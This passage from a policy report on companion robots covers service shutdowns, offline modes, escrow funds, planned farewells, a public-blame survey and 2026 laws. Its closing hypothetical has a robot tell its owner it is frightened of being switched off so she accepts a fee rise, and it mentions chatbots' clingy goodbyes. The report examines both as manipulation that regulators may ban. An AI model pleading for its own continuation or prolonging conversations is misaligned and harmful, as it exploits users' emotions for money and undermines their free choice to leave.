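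Software that works without the company's servers protects users more directly from a shutdown. The reading robot Luka kept working offline for years after children had outgrown it. *Towards Sustainable IoT* (2022) describes two other connected devices that remained useful. A final update let people use the Aether speaker as an ordinary Bluetooth speaker, and an independent consultancy revived the Little Printer after its maker ended the service, but Jibo's owners got no similar help.

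Yang and colleagues propose three levels of service: full service when the robot is online, a reduced mode on the home network, and basic companionship with no connection. The reduced modes would need more powerful hardware, which would raise the price, and someone would still have to fix security flaws. A simpler language model might also make the robot seem like a different character. Makers could test this by letting owners try the offline mode for a week while the full service is still available.

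Reserves would help protect users if a maker failed before finishing this work. A company could deposit its code and server instructions with a third party, which would release them if the company closed. It could also set aside part of each robot's purchase price for running costs. If a robot cost $4 a month to run, $48 would pay for a year. Yang and colleagues suggest that regulators could require insurance, a fund of this kind or a written transition plan before a robot goes on sale. These requirements would make it harder for small companies to enter the market. Creditors might also claim the money unless it was legally separate. Code alone would not help most families, as OpenMoxie's technical demands showed.

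### Planned farewells

In their 2022 paper "Designing for Exit", Elin Björling and Laurel Riek argued that designers should plan how a robot will leave people's lives as well as how it will enter them. Jonas and colleagues note that companies often design a robot's introduction carefully to build a bond but give its departure far less attention.

Khan and Blagrove point out that researchers running long studies also often treat collecting the robot as a matter of logistics, although it may be a forced separation for the participant. They want the exit and a debriefing to be part of the study's design. Researchers could tell participants the end date at the outset, reduce the robot's use over several weeks, let participants keep a photograph or recording, and arrange a call afterwards.

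It is unknown whether a gradual ending reduces distress. The children who outgrew Luka used it less and less without apparent harm, but they chose the pace themselves. A staged goodbye could also make the loss feel larger. One person who watched videos of Moxie's closure complained that the robot had been "coded to more or less simulate death". Since research robots have to be returned, a study could randomly assign some participants to a gradual ending and others to the usual collection, then ask both groups a month later how they feel.

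### Who the public holds responsible

In a 2025 survey, Yang and colleagues showed 72 American adults clips of children distressed by Moxie's closure. Participants chose from a list who they thought was responsible and explained their choices in writing. The 70 who gave personal details had an average age of 42, and half had children.

They most often blamed the robot company for mismanaging its money or failing to plan for a closure. They also blamed developers for making the robot depend on servers, marketing staff for advertising it as a companion, parents for letting the bond become so strong, and the government. Democrats tended to stress the company's failures and want legislation, while Republicans placed more responsibility on parents and preferred market solutions, such as a $10 monthly fee to keep the robot running. Parents wrote about how to guide a child through the loss, such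 as by seeing a counsellor or phasing the robot out gradually, while people without children were more likely to ask why anyone had bought the robot.

Participants were almost evenly split on whether the law should require such services to continue, and many were unsure. Supporters wanted offline software, open code or government support. Some opponents asked who would pay a bankrupt company's bills. Others thought that keeping the robot running would prolong an unhealthy dependency, or that children have to learn about loss.

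The survey shows the range of opinion better than it shows how common each opinion is. The political comparison rests on 14 Democrats and 16 Republicans, and one researcher did the initial coding of the answers. Participants had just watched four minutes of upset children, which probably made them more inclined to blame someone. None were chosen because their own family had lost a Moxie.

### The law in December 2026

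The laws most directly relevant to companion robots were written mainly for software. Whether they cover a robot usually depends on what it does, especially whether it talks.

| Law | Is a physical robot covered? | What it requires on dependence | Protection when a service ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, if it uses AI | No manipulation or exploitation of vulnerability likely to cause significant harm | None specific to closures |
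| California's companion chatbot law | Probably, if it talks and sustains a relationship | No general duty; disclosure and break reminders for minors | None |
| New York's AI companion law | Probably, if it remembers users and discusses personal matters | Regular reminders that it is not human | None |
| China's rules on human-like services | Probably, if it imitates a human personality | No inducing of dependence; warnings and time reminders | Notice to users |
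| California's AI toy ban | Yes, if it is for children under 16 and contains a companion chatbot | Bans sale altogether | None |

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU AI Act has banned two kinds of AI that distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The first uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The second exploits vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The second ban could protect a lonely 80-year-old because of her age, but a lonely 40-year-old would have to show that isolation counts as a social situation. The Act also requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious, as it usually is with a robot.

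California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026 and covers AI that converses in natural language, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship. The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026), exempts voice-controlled speakers only if they neither sustain a relationship nor produce responses likely to stir emotion. The law firm ZwillGen concludes that the duties apply to any AI capable of serving emotional needs. That would include Hyodol and ElliQ if they were sold in California, but not Paro, which does not talk. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* warns that it may be hard to tell when a relationship counts as sustained.

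Even where SB 243 applies, it does little to protect adult robot owners from dependence. A company has to tell adults that the companion is artificial only if a reasonable person would mistake it for a human, and few people would make that mistake about a doll. It must always tell minors. Another law, which the governor signed in September 2026, will limit how long minors can talk to chatbots and require companies to alert parents to threats of self-harm (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*).

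New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts. It also requires a notice at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and another at least every three hours if the interaction continues. The three-hour interval suits an app better than a robot, because people who talk to their robot in short exchanges, as in the Tokyo trial, would hear only the first notice.

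China's Interim Measures, which took effect on 15 July 2026, go furthest in addressing dependence. They apply to services that imitate human personality and communication to provide continuing emotional interaction. A draft from December 2025 covered "products or services". The final text refers only to services, but a talking robot that relies on an online service would probably still be covered. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026) treats the Measures and China's new standards for humanoid robots as parts of one framework.

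Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) sets out the main duties. Companies may not induce emotional dependence that damages users' real relationships, or manipulate users into unreasonable decisions against their interests. They must stop when a user asks to leave and may not prolong the conversation, which would rule out the clingy goodbyes found in chatbots. They may not offer minors a virtual relative or partner. They must let users copy and delete their conversations, and must give advance notice if the service ends, or announce it promptly if that is impossible. The Measures do not set a notice period or require refunds or offline software. They encourage some uses, including companionship for older people, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services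 Take Effect* (2026).

California's toy ban, SB 867, is the only one of these laws written for physical products. It forbids making or selling a toy with a companion chatbot, and defines a toy as something designed, marketed or manufactured for play by children under 16. The governor signed it in September 2026. It should take effect in January 2027, the usual date for California statutes passed that year, and it expires in January 2031. *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor’s Desk*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office, justifies the ban mainly by the lack of safeguards in existing toys, some of which have discussed sexually explicit topics. Families may keep toys they already own, but manufacturers have no duty to keep those toys running. The EU's new toy safety regulation instead requires manufacturers to consider risks to children's mental health, but it does not apply until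 August 2030.

### A price rise and a closure

Suppose the woman from the earlier example, who would pay up to $60 a month to keep her own robot, is paying $20. Her robot talks and depends on its maker's servers. After two years the maker raises the fee to $55. When she tries to cancel, the robot tells her it is frightened of being switched off, and she pays the new fee. A year later the company closes with a week's notice.

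None of the five laws limits the fee, but in China the plea could break both the rule against manipulation and the rule against obstructing users who want to leave. In the EU, the plea could be illegal if it caused significant harm, and whether an extra $420 a year is significant might depend on her income. California's and New York's companion laws do not address the plea.

China's penalties might not deter the maker. If 5,000 owners paid the extra $35 a month, the maker would earn another $175,000 monthly, while the maximum fine under the Measures is about $15,000, or $30,000 if users' life or health suffers. Regulators can also order a company to stop the service, but that would take the robot away from the users they were trying to protect.

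When the company closes, only the Chinese rules give her specific protections. They require the company to notify her in advance, though a week's notice would probably be enough, and to let her copy her conversations. Ordinary consumer law might entitle her to a refund, but a bankrupt company may have no money to pay it. If the robot were a toy for her grandson, California's ban would stop shops from selling new ones but would not cover the one he already had.

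An offline mode would help her with both the price and the closure. If a robot that worked without the servers was worth $35 a month to her, she would pay at most $25 for the full service, because she could refuse and still keep most of what she valued. The maker could not charge her $55 unless the robot's pleading raised the amount she was willing to pay. After the closure, she could keep using the robot in its reduced form until its motors or battery failed.
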